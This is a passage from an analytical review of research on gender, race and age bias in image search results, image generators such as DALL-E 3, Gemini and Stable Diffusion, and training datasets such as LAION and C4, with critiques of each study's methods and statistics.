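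The effects on the scores were small. Each year of age added about 0.04 points, or 1.6 points over 40 years, though that could still matter if an employer ranks CVs whose scores are all in the nineties. Preferring experience can be reasonable, so the bias is clearer in the first step, where the model invented less experience for women without any reason. More capable models have since replaced GPT-4o mini, and they may write or score CVs differently.

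### Real queries and real candidates

Researchers chose the search terms in all of these audits. Gleason and colleagues instead used queries that people had typed. In 2020 they recruited a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, 926 of whom installed a browser extension that recorded their browsing. This produced 54,070 different image queries. The researchers removed searches for named people, such as Taylor Swift, and searches that specified a group, such as "fall outfits women", because those terms largely determine who appears in the results. That left 1,481 queries, about 3% of the total.

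Fashion accounted for over 30% of these, far more than any other subject. When the researchers ran the queries on Google and Bing in August 2022, the most common skin tone was the second lightest of the ten shades on the Monk scale. In 11 of the 15 largest categories, the median age of the people shown was below the US median. There is no census of skin tones, so we can't tell from the most common shade alone how far darker skin is under-represented. To protect the workers who labelled the pictures, the researchers removed queries that returned sexual images, so the sample leaves out some of the worst results. This filter would probably have removed Noble's examples of Black girls and pornography.

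Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2025), in *Campaigning through the lens of Google*, studied searches that voters might plausibly make. They searched for all 5,883 candidates in Switzerland's federal elections of October 2023, about three weeks and one week before the vote. Women made up 42.5% of the candidates and about 39% of the people pictured. In an earlier audit of general political queries in 60 countries, cited in the paper, women made up only 29%. One would expect a smaller gap when searching for candidates by name, because the name largely determines whom the results should show.

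Women candidates smiled in 65% of their pictures and men in 61%. Women also showed slightly more positive and less negative emotion, especially in conservative parties, but most cantons had no clear difference. Many of these pictures probably come from the campaigns, so Google may only be reproducing how candidates chose to present themselves.

The researchers also compared the search results with candidates' votes. The emotions in the pictures predicted some of the variation in votes, but the share of women in the pictures didn't. The results did not support the researchers' expectation that negative expressions would reduce women's votes. Women received about 21% more personal votes than men with the same party, experience and position on the list.

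Men had one advantage in ordinary web search, where the rank-weighted share of first-round results from news media was about 4 percentage points higher for them than for women. In the paper's model, going from no news sources to only news sources is associated with 31% more votes, so a 4-point gap would be associated with only about 1% more, although the paper suggests that such a gap could have substantial electoral effects. Even the 1% may not be an effect of Google, because popular candidates attract both coverage and votes.

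### Do the results exaggerate the world?

Four of the audits allow a direct comparison between women's share of the results and their share of an occupation or a candidate list.

| Study | Women in reality | Women in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 50% of an occupation | 45% |
| Metaxa and colleagues | 50% of an occupation | 42% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues, 2024 | 46%, averaged over 685 occupations | 42.5% |
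| Rohrbach and colleagues | 42.5% of Swiss candidates | 39% |

The results consistently showed too few women, by 3.5 to 8 percentage points. Most people who have heard of this research probably know the chief executive example, which suggests a much larger bias because the gap there was 16 points.

It is less clear whether image search also exaggerates job stereotypes, making male-dominated jobs look more male and female-dominated jobs more female. Kay and colleagues found weak evidence that it does, while Pew Research Center found that gender was lopsided in fewer searches than occupations. Guilbeault and colleagues found stronger gender associations in pictures than in text for both male and female words, but text does not measure who does a job. The evidence supports an average tilt towards men, but it does not prove that image search exaggerates stereotypes.

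None of these audits could separate the effect of Google's ranking from the effect of the pictures available to it. Guilbeault and colleagues found similar gender and age patterns on Wikipedia and IMDb, which Google's image ranking doesn't control, and this suggests that much of the bias was already in the pictures. The most common sources of the Google pictures in their 2024 study were personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock photo sites. A search engine that sampled all of these sites fairly would still return too few pictures of women if those sites had published too few.

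### How long the effects last outside the laboratory

The experiments consistently show that pictures can shift judgements straight after people see them, but they provide little evidence about whether the effect lasts. The two-week gap in the experiment by Kay and colleagues came before participants saw the pictures. Vlasceanu and Amodio measured beliefs and hiring choices within the same session. The longest follow-up, in the 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues, came after three days and used the disputed implicit test instead of asking people again what they believed.

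Small effects might build up. Kay and colleagues refer to cultivation theory, an idea from research on television, which holds that people who repeatedly see the same portrayals gradually come to believe them. If each viewing moved a person's estimate 7% of the way towards the share on the page, and nothing were forgotten, ten viewings would close about half the gap (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48 of it would remain). But the estimate would never move past the share on the page, so someone who correctly believes that an occupation is 50% female, and keeps seeing pages with 45%, would end up wrong by at most 5 points.

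That limit applies only to estimates of numbers, not to whether a viewer feels welcome in an occupation or to the larger gaps for particular jobs and countries. People also forget, and they meet doctors and engineers outside search results, which should weaken the effect.

Ordinary searching differs from the experiments in other ways too. Participants looked at pictures of one occupation after another and then answered questions about those occupations. Gleason and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of real image queries are open-ended searches for people, and many of those are for clothes. Someone looking for a haircut or a jacket may not think about jobs at all. But a count of queries doesn't include the pictures of workers that people see in many places outside image search, such as news pages and slides for which somebody else did the searching.

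The votes in Switzerland are the only real decisions measured in these studies, and the evidence from them is only a correlation. Researchers could run a stronger test, which might not need Google's cooperation, by recruiting people to install a browser extension, as 926 of Gleason's participants did. The extension would change the mix of women and men in image results for half of the recruits, chosen at random. After several months, the researchers could ask all the recruits about occupations they had searched for and some they had not.

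## Image generators: audits of what they draw by default

Auditors of image generators usually write a prompt that names no sex or race, such as "a photo of a surgeon", and run it many times. They then label the people in the pictures and compare each group's share with a baseline, as in audits of image search.

### Prompts for "a person"

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two image generators with simple prompts that didn't name a job. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in late January 2026. Each model drew 400 pictures for each of four prompts, which all ended with the word "photorealistic", and software labelled the 3,200 faces. Gemini drew women in 93.7% of its pictures, and GPT Image drew men in 70.6%.

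| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

GPT almost never draws women when prompted with "a human being" but favours them when prompted with "someone", so an audit's conclusion about gender bias depends on which wording it uses.

The software labelled 96.9% of the people in GPT's pictures and 95.9% of those in Gemini's as white. Measurements of skin colour suggest that these race labels are too crude. For "a person", the average on the ten-shade Monk scale was 3.5 for GPT and 5.1, near the middle, for Gemini, so the software evidently labelled many medium-toned faces as white. Dark skin was still rare by either method, with none of GPT's pictures and only about 2% of Gemini's falling into the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick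 types.

Balestri also reports that the women pictured had darker skin than the men, perhaps because of warm-toned make-up. The averages for each prompt don't show this pattern for GPT. "Someone", the only GPT prompt that produced mostly women, had the lightest average skin tone, and "an individual", which produced 92% men, had the darkest. Much of the overall association is probably because Gemini drew both more women and darker skin than GPT.

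### Prompts for jobs

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial models on the same 75 job prompts in July 2025 and collected 965 pictures. Men appeared in 61% of them. The models overrepresented men compared with the US workforce in all three groups of jobs: 93.0% against about 81% for stereotypically male jobs, 22.5% against about 17% for stereotypically female jobs, and 68.3% against about 50% for the rest.

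Men made up 22.5% of the people the models drew in female-dominated jobs, compared with 17% of the US workforce in those jobs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Contreras mistakenly reports it as 5.6 points fewer men and concludes that the models exaggerate stereotypes. The results instead resemble those for image search, with a general tilt towards men and no proof that female-dominated jobs look more female than they are. The labour figures are also less reliable than official tables, because Contreras had four language models look them up. Contreras works for Aymara, the company that makes the testing tool.

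A model can draw men and women about equally often overall and still strongly stereotype jobs. Gen-4, from the video company Runway, had the lowest overall share of men at 46.7%, but it drew men in 96% of the male jobs and 4% of the female ones. Amazon's Nova Canvas was much more even, with 64% and 37.5%, and was the only model without a significant difference between the two groups. With only about 25 pictures per group, though, the 95% interval around the 64% runs from about 45% to 80%, so Nova Canvas may still stereotype jobs.

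Newer products show a similar bias. According to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew men in 73.9% of 134 pictures for 67 occupations. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the work instead. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 on software engineers. Both produced a more even gender balance in pictures of groups than in pictures of one person, a difference that an audit using only portraits would miss. GPT Image 2's groups showed no significant skew toward men, and Imagen 4's showed a small one. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) reports that the race and gender associations in OpenAI's video generator matched real disparities across 17 occupations and 7 awards.

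### Opposite results from the same model

Two teams tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2024 and got opposite results. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) generated about 50 pictures of each of 30 jobs with each of four models, roughly 6,000 in total, and labelled them by hand. DALL-E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of the jobs. Women made up 78% of its CEOs, 82% of its surgeons and 73% of its pilots. Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, two open models from Stability AI, drew only men as CEOs, and 98% of the CEOs drawn by Meta's Emu were men.

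For *The Digital Mirror* (2025), Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala used DALL-E 3 to generate pictures of people at work in March and April 2024. Of the 311 usable pictures, 272 (87%) showed men. Even for jobs in which women make up over 90% of Finnish workers, fewer than half of the pictures showed women. They also tested Ideogram, a rival generator. Women made up 53% of the people it drew, and their share was within the range of the Finnish workforce in all five groups of jobs.

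The most likely explanation is that the teams accessed the model in different ways. Hammad and Sowah used OpenAI's programming interface, which returned a rewritten version of each prompt along with the picture. "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When they added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the system still rewrote it, this time to describe a Middle Eastern man in his 40s. The Finnish team typed its requests into ChatGPT, which may have rewritten them under different rules. OpenAI could also have changed the system between the two tests.

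Hammad and Sowah ask whether DALL-E 3 was over-correcting. It clearly was for pilots, since 73% of those it drew were women, far above an equal split and even further above the 5.8% of airline pilots who are women. Later OpenAI models drew mostly men again. GPT Image 1 drew 67% men in Contreras's job prompts, and GPT Image 1.5 drew 71% in Balestri's test. Google's models differ from each other even more. Imagen 4 drew 52% men for Contreras and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew 6% for Balestri, though their prompts differed.

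Balestri suggests that Google's attempts to increase diversity may have caused Gemini's tendency to draw women. This is possible, but such attempts would normally affect race too, as they did when Gemini drew Black and Asian Nazi soldiers in 2024. Here, the classifier labeled nearly everyone as white.

### Newer versions of Stable Diffusion

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion, using 2,000 pictures from each, covering 20 jobs and five prompt phrasings. Software labelled 77.0% of the people as men for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for XL and 70.1% for 3 Medium. In the ten jobs traditionally associated with women, it labelled 57.6% as men.

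That last figure is doubtful. Hammad and Sowah labelled Stable Diffusion XL's nurses by hand and found only women, but Gupta and Brown's software labelled 40% of the same model's nurses as men. The prompts differed slightly, but the software probably also mistook many women for men. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures and disagreed with two labels. If both were women labelled as men, the error rate for women would be about one in seven, and a check this small could easily miss a higher rate. The researchers also ran Stable Diffusion XL at 512 pixels a side instead of the 1,024 it was designed for, which can distort its pictures. The comparison between versions holds only if the software made similar errors on all four.

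Gupta and Brown also conclude that newer versions are more sensitive to phrasing, because the typical spread in the share of men across the five phrasings rose from 9.6 to 13.3 points. But with only 20 pictures per phrasing, chance alone would produce a spread of about 11 points in a job split evenly between men and women (√(0.5 × 0.5/20) ≈ 0.11), and less in a job where nearly everyone is a man. Much of the apparent sensitivity may therefore be noise. Chance may also explain the finding that women's jobs are more sensitive, since they are closer to an even split.

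The share of people the software labelled white rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in 3 Medium. This is close to the non-Hispanic white share of the US population, but far above the world's. The software labelled only 0.7% of the people Indian. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) points out that some earlier audits would have missed this because they compared only white and non-white shares.

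### The audits of 2023

The first widely cited audits found that image generators mostly favoured men and light skin. Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion drew darker-skinned faces for "terrorist" and "illegal person", and that it kept some stereotypes even when given prompts meant to counter them. In *Stable Bias*, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues tested about 150 occupations on several models and found that men and white people dominated the images. Bloomberg found that women made up 7% of the doctors Stable Diffusion drew, compared with 39% of American doctors. Generators no longer all favour men, as DALL-E 3 and Gemini show, but both models that Balestri tested still default to light skin for "a person". Commercial products also now put more steps between the user's words and the picture, so an audit of an open model is a weaker guide to them than it used to be.

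### How the people are shown

Counting men and women only partly captures what viewers see as bias. A generator can draw equal numbers of each but show them doing different things. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) collected human ratings of pictures from five models and found that the ratings agreed only partly with the usual bias measures.

*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) asked four open models for pictures of a man and a woman in each of 20 jobs. Each pair of pictures started from the same random noise, and their prompts differed by only one word. An AI model then described each picture, with instructions to write "the person" and not to guess the sex. In all four generators, men more often did the work, looked down at it and held the tools, while women more often posed or stood idle. The describing model could still see the person's sex and might have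 called the same stance "posing" more readily for a woman, so the researchers also measured posture and held objects with separate software.

The difference in activity did not appear in plain portraits whose prompts named no job. It tended to be larger in jobs that few women do, significantly so in three of the four generators. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator. The differences in layout form in the first 10 to 20% of the steps that turn noise into a picture. When the researchers used the prompt for a man in the early steps and then switched to the prompt for a woman, three of the generators drew a woman in only 50 to 81% of cases.

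Leppälampi and colleagues found that 73% of the women in their pictures smiled, compared with 30% of the men. The gap also appeared within jobs done mainly by women, where 82% of Ideogram's women and 50% of its men smiled, and it was about as wide in DALL-E 3. Differences between jobs could still explain some of the overall gap, since people may expect a nurse to smile more than a welder. DALL-E 3 gave grey hair or wrinkles to 60 of its 272 men and one of its 39 women.

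In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested who helps whom by asking seven models for scenes such as a drowning, a flat fire or a fall on a subway platform, with someone nearby. When the prompt didn't specify anyone's sex, men made up 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders. Men do drown and die in road accidents more often than women, though the paper treats equal shares as unbiased. When the prompt specified the bystander's sex, men helped in 61.5% of scenes and women in 55.6%. Dark-skinned bystanders helped slightly more often than light-skinned ones.

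The gap between the sexes varied widely by model. The paper's bias score implies that one sex helped about 2.6 times as often as the other in pictures from ByteDance's Seedream 5, but only 1.08 times as often in those from GPT Image 1.5. The gap across all the pictures is smaller than the gap in six of the seven models, which suggests that women helped more often in some of them. According to the paper's main text, every model made ten pictures per prompt, but according to its appendix, the commercial models made only one, so the scores for individual models may be based on very few pictures.

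Even when a prompt specifies race, image generators can draw people of some races as more attractive than others. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, had 27 systems draw people with 14 racial or national labels, and scored the faces with software trained on human ratings of attractiveness. On both main measures, every system's white faces scored higher than its Black and Nigerian ones. Because the software might itself favour white faces, the researchers also ran it on photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black faces on the two measures was 0.23 and 0.38 in photographs, but 0.61 and 0.74 in generated pictures, so bias in the software can't explain the whole gap.

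In an experiment from the same study, 570 Americans assessed job applicants. Those who had seen profiles with AI-generated faces recommended 72.5% of a later set of real candidates for an interview, compared with 77.4% among those who had seen only real faces. The researchers had chosen very attractive AI faces, so typical AI faces would probably have a smaller effect.

None of these recent audits measured how often a generator places a group in poor surroundings, though Alvero and colleagues cite earlier work that linked darker skin with low-status settings. The evidence on sexualisation is also older. According to Balestri, Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan found in 2023 that Stable Diffusion sexualised women from non-Western regions.

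The setting of a picture can depend on who asks for it. When Hammad and Sowah used a Pakistani phone number to ask Meta's Emu for a politician through WhatsApp, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag. Ghanaian flags appeared when they used a Ghanaian number. Meta hasn't confirmed that it uses such information.

### What outside audits cannot tell

The same skew could come from the training pictures, later tuning towards images people like, prompt rewriting or filtering. Comparing versions rarely separates these causes because, as Alvero and colleagues note, a new release usually changes several at once. Contreras thinks Amazon most likely made Nova Canvas more balanced by rewriting prompts or filtering pictures, but outsiders can't check this.

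Gupta and Brown ran Stable Diffusion, an open model, on their own computer, where no company could rewrite the prompt. Any real tilt towards men must therefore come from the model itself, though the cause could be its training data, its tuning or both.

The rewritten prompts that Hammad and Sowah received are the most direct evidence about commercial products in any of these audits. Hammad and Sowah quote two of them but don't report how many specified a woman. If about 82% of the surgeon prompts did, the rewriting would explain the whole result, but if only half did, the image model must have added to the skew.

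Refusals can also distort the counts. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it "censorship bias" when filters suppress or alter pictures of certain groups. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, including 44.0% of those about race, while GPT Image 2 returned none for only 0.3%, so the two models' average scores cover different sets of prompts. In Contreras's audit, Amazon's Titan refused nine of the 25 stereotypically male jobs, and men made up 48.5% of the pictures it produced. If it had drawn men for those nine jobs as often as for the other 16, the share would have been about 52%.

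## Training data: what it contains and how it reaches the output

Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from a public collection of images and captions, so researchers can check whether the skew in the models' output was already in the data. The collection comes from LAION, a German non-profit. In 2021 it released LAION-400M, which has about 414 million image-caption pairs, and in 2022 it released LAION-5B, which has more than 5 billion. The English part of LAION-5B, called LAION-2B-en, supplied the training images for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

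### How a web crawl becomes a training set

LAION starts from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that an American non-profit collects. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) explains that software searches the archive for images with alt-text and treats that text as the caption. It then downloads the pictures and drops very small ones and those with very short captions.

The last step removes most of the remaining pairs. CLIP turns each picture and its caption into embeddings, and the software discards the pair if their cosine similarity is too low. The cut-off was 0.30 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. For LAION-5B, about 50 billion pairs reached this step and roughly a tenth were kept.

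Some of the practices that shape image search also shape the captions. Many site owners write alt-text to raise a page's search ranking, and Hong and colleagues found that pictures from stock photo sites pass the CLIP filter much more often than average. If stock agencies mostly label white men as "CEO", as Golebiewski and boyd suggested, an image generator can learn that association from the same pictures.

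### Sexualised and hateful material

For *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe searched LAION-400M soon after its release, using a page LAION had built for it. Words such as "Asian", "Latina", "aunty" and "nun" brought up pornography. The page used CLIP to find the nearest pictures, so the results might have reflected CLIP's associations more than the contents of the dataset. To check, the researchers counted captions. Of the 37,769 that contained "Latina", 28% had a word such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or the web address. The figure was 34% for "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, and 16% for "nun".

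These percentages are rough. The word list included "hot" and "adult", which are often harmless, and the paper doesn't say whether "photo" counted as a match for "hot". LAION's own automatic label rated 79% of the flagged "desi" pictures as unlikely to be unsafe. Either the label missed a lot of pornography or the word list caught a lot of innocent pictures, and probably both. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher identified images of child sexual abuse in it, and released a cleaned version in 2024.

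In 2023, Robert Wolfe and colleagues tested nine CLIP-type models for sexual objectification. They borrowed a method from psychology, using photographs of fully or partly clothed women showing an emotion. The models associated the partly clothed women less strongly with the emotion on their faces, and a captioning program built on CLIP mentioned emotion less than half as often for them. The models also associated pictures of women in professions such as medicine more strongly with sexual descriptions than pictures of men in the same professions. Training on data like LAION's would be expected to produce these results, but Wolfe's team did not retrain a model without the pornography to see whether the effect disappeared.

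The captions contain hate speech as well. For *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues ran hate-detection software on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. It flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-2B-en captions, a difference of 46 captions in every 100,000. The abstract gives the relative increase as nearly 12%, a cautious figure because it compares the top of the confidence interval for LAION-400M with the bottom of the one for LAION-2B-en.

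The software's errors could matter more than that difference. It gave a hate score of 0.90 to a caption that was a political headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. At an overall rate of 0.3%, wrongly flagging one harmless caption in a thousand would produce about a third of all flagged captions. The rise also may not be due to size itself, because LAION had lowered the CLIP cut-off for the larger dataset.

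LAION marks unsafe pictures with a classifier that ignores the caption. The paper reports that in LAION-2B-en, the software rated about 6.25% of the captions beside unsafe pictures as probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of those beside safe pictures. But safe pictures are far more common, so these rates imply that removing every picture marked unsafe would leave about two thirds of the hateful captions.

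### Faces labelled "criminal"

Vile captions may have little effect on a model, so *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested models directly. It used CLIP-type models from the OpenCLIP project that shared the same design but were trained on either LAION-400M or LAION-2B-en. The models were shown 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. Each model had to match each portrait to one of eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. All but the first came from a test in OpenAI's original CLIP paper, in which about 14% of the pictures of Black people got a demeaning label such as "gorilla".

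The table gives the share of portraits that the largest model and one of the smaller ones labelled "criminal".

| Group | Large, 400M | Large, 2B | Small, 400M | Small, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12% | 77% | 99% | 80% |
| Latino men | 2% | 71% | 98% | 51% |
| White men | 8% | 61% | 89% | 33% |
| Asian men | 0% | 29% | 89% | 10% |
| Black women | 21% | 41% | 81% | 8% |
| Latina women | 4% | 39% | 16% | 1% |
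| White women | 2% | 23% | 9% | 1% |
| Asian women | 0% | 7% | 11% | 0% |

With more data, the large model used the label "criminal" more and the small one used it less, so bigger datasets do not consistently make models more racist. For men, the large model mostly replaced one insult with another. "Criminal" rose by 65 points for Black men, while "suspicious person" fell by about as much and "human being" barely changed. Results did get worse for white women, with "human being" down by 56 points.

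The test makes the model choose among seven insults and one neutral label, "a human being", which people rarely use to caption a portrait. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that swapping that label for a synonym could reverse the results, so the test is a poor guide to how often a model brings up crime unprompted. The comparison between groups is harder to dismiss, because the models chose from the same eight labels for everyone. With all three model designs and both datasets, the models labeled Black men "criminal" more often than other men, and Black women more often than other women.

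A model that rarely makes one kind of insulting error may still make others. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced a dataset built much like LAION's, found that its models almost never matched a face to a non-human label. But the same models misclassified 20.7% of Black men in one test set as women.

### Who appears in the pictures

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million links from the 2024 release and found 79,902 usable faces. One classifier labelled 57 to 61% of them as men, and another labelled more than 70%. The sampling error is only about half a percentage point, so the choice of classifier affects the result far more. Both classifiers labelled 50 to 60% of the faces as white. Both also found relatively more women among the younger faces and more men among the older ones, the same pattern that Guilbeault and colleagues found in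 Google's pictures.

The researchers' score for anger implies that about three quarters of the angry faces were men's. But the emotion software is right only 66% of the time on its own test set, and it may label men's faces as angry more readily than women's.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled nearly the whole dataset. Software found about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to label. Three AI models labelled a few million of them. The researchers then trained classifiers on the labels the models agreed on, and the classifiers labelled the rest. Men made up 42% of the people and women 35%, and the others were unclear or mixed. Race was unclear for more than half. On race, two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier (kappa of 0.65 against 0.64).

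The researchers then selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Compared with the whole dataset, the share of men in these images was 57% higher, the share of Black people 51% higher, and the share of Middle Eastern people about three times as high. The shares of white and East Asian people were each 22% lower.

A picture with "murder" in its caption may show a victim, a detective or an actor, so these figures don't show which people the captions describe as criminals. The Middle Eastern figure may also be too high, because the race classifier learned from pictures whose captions mentioned related countries and could have come to treat a war zone as a sign of ethnicity. In either case, a generator trained on the same image-caption pairs could learn the association between group and crime.

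### Filters that change who is left

Developers filter text and pictures to remove abuse, pornography and mismatched captions, but the filters can also remove harmless material. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) showed this for C4, a collection of English text that Google researchers made from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. One filter deleted every page containing any word from a blocklist originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete. It removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

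Much of what the filter removed was not obscene. In a sample of deleted pages, only 31% fell into largely sexual topics, and others concerned medicine or law. A set of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "gay" or "lesbian" included discussions of same-sex marriage and relationships.

C4 would still not have been representative without the blocklist. African American English made up 0.07% of pages after filtering and, judging by the removal rates, about 0.11% before. Most of the shortage therefore existed before filtering, unless the dialect classifier, which was trained on tweets, fails to detect the dialect in longer texts.

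Dodge and colleagues also looked for a link between C4 and a model trained on it. They asked the model ambiguous questions, such as which of two women was a bad driver, and it favoured Jewish people over Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". C4's articles from Al Jazeera showed no gap. They chose this pair because the model's answers about it were among the most lopsided, and they say they have not shown that the text caused the answers.

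The CLIP filter for pictures has subtler effects, since its designers meant it to judge captions, not people. Hong and colleagues applied it to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's raw data and kept the best-scoring 30%. Among pictures with a single face, the share of women fell from about 41% to 38%. The filter removed more pictures of older women than of older men, but fewer of girls and young women than of boys and young men. CLIP learned mainly from English captions, and the pass rates imply that the filter raised the English share of captions from 36% to about 57%.

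Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because groups that were already scarce lost the most, but their results on race don't fit that description. Faces that CLIP placed nearest to Black people in a reference set passed the filter more often than those nearest to white people, and those nearest to Asian people passed least often. Some of these differences may come from the websites rather than the filter, since a group will lose pictures if the websites that show it have poor alt-text.

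CLIP can also score a demeaning caption higher than an accurate one. Birhane and colleagues tested it on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, below LAION-400M's cut-off, while one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31 and would have passed. The comparison is unfair because the second caption also mentions her smile and the colour of her clothes, which CLIP can match to the picture. Changing only "astronaut" to "housewife" would have been a better test.

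In 2022, OpenAI found that removing sexual and violent pictures from DALL-E 2's training data had made captions with the word "woman" 14% less frequent, but those with "man" only 6% less frequent. It suggested that the web shows women in sexual contexts more often, and that the filter may have been more likely to classify pictures of women as sexual. To correct the imbalance, OpenAI used a second classifier to estimate how much each remaining picture resembled the unfiltered data, then gave more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filter had removed disproportionately. This nearly closed the gap, but it could only restore the original balance, including any skew already in the data.

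### From captions to models

Girrbach and colleagues used their labels to test how closely models reflect such data. They took 2,261 words for kinds of people from the list that Guilbeault and colleagues had used for image search. For each word, they calculated the share of women in the LAION-400M pictures whose captions contained it, leaving out pictures that showed both sexes. They also measured whether the word's embedding in a CLIP model lay closer to pictures of women or of men. The two measures correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which pictures were used for comparison. The correlation was 0.80 for two early versions of Stable Diffusion, which generated up to 100 usable pictures per word.

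Squaring these correlations gives the paper's headline result, that simple co-occurrence predicts 60 to 70% of the gender bias in the models. This percentage is the share of the variation between words, not of the total bias. Suppose three jobs have 20%, 40% and 60% women in the data, and a model draws 0%, 20% and 40%. The data would predict the differences between jobs perfectly, even though the model drew 20 points too few women for each job. The prediction would also be perfect if the model exaggerated the differences by drawing 10%, 40% and 70%. A high figure therefore shows that the model ranks words much as its data do, but not whether it amplifies the bias.

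The remaining 30 to 40% could also have causes other than the model. Errors in the labels and chance variation in the generated pictures would both weaken the correlation. Some of it may also come from other data, because Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B rather than on LAION-400M, and it processes prompts with OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are secret. The results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures of non-white people had captions containing these words.

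### Whether models amplify the bias in their data

Measuring amplification requires comparing the levels themselves. Researchers don't all use the term in the same way. Gupta and Brown, for example, compare Stable Diffusion's output with the US workforce, which measures the combined effect of the data and the model. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared it with LAION. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, then amplification is

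A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Researchers tested 62 occupations with four prompts and 500 pictures per prompt. They first compared the output with a random sample of training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. On average, Stable Diffusion 1.4's output was 12.57 points further from an even split than the sample was.

But captions differ from test prompts. About 60% of them stated the person's sex, more often when it was unexpected. Captions stated the sex of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. In captions, "president" also often meant the head of a company or a local association, whereas the model drew leaders of countries. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with captions that more closely resembled the prompts.

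| Captions compared with the prompts | Amplification in points |
|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those that don't state a sex | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Those that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves, reused as prompts | 0.68 |

Suppose half of the training captions containing "engineer" state a sex. Women appear in 45% of those pictures and 15% of the others, or 30% overall. Given the prompt "a photo of an engineer", the model draws 14% women. Amplification is how much further the output is from an even split than the training data is. Measured against all the pictures, it is |14 − 50| − |30 − 50| = 16 points. Measured against only the pictures whose captions, like the prompt, state no sex, it is |14 − 50| − |15 − 50| = 1 point, because the model has learned almost exactly how often women appear with the word "engineer"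 when no sex is stated.

The last figure in the table understates amplification because it includes captions that state a sex. The model draws the stated sex 98% of the time, which leaves almost no room for amplification. For captions that state no sex, amplification is 2.05 points. The averages also hide differences between prompts. After both adjustments, amplification was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone in the occupation but 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" someone in the same occupation. Some amplification remains, though much less than the first comparison suggested.

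When people caption a picture of a woman "female engineer" and a picture of a man just "engineer", the model learns that an engineer is a man, however many women the pictures show. The cause is then the captions rather than the model, but the user still gets 14% women from a collection with 30%. Adding more pictures of women might do little good if their captions all say "female".

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* still uses the first comparison. Its example of amplification is an engineer prompt that produced 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training pictures. Seshadri and colleagues use the same numbers to argue against amplification, because women made up 10% of the training pictures whose captions stated no sex.

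### AI-made pictures in new training sets

New crawls also collect the output of older models. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) mentions the concern that this could create a feedback loop, in which each generation of models learns from the skewed pictures of the last. In the invented example, if the model made 30% of the "engineer" pictures in the next dataset, the share of women would fall from 30% to about 25% (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 14). Models produce enough pictures for this to matter. Google's Nano Banana generators alone have made several times as many pictures as LAION-5B has pairs, though many never reach a public web page.

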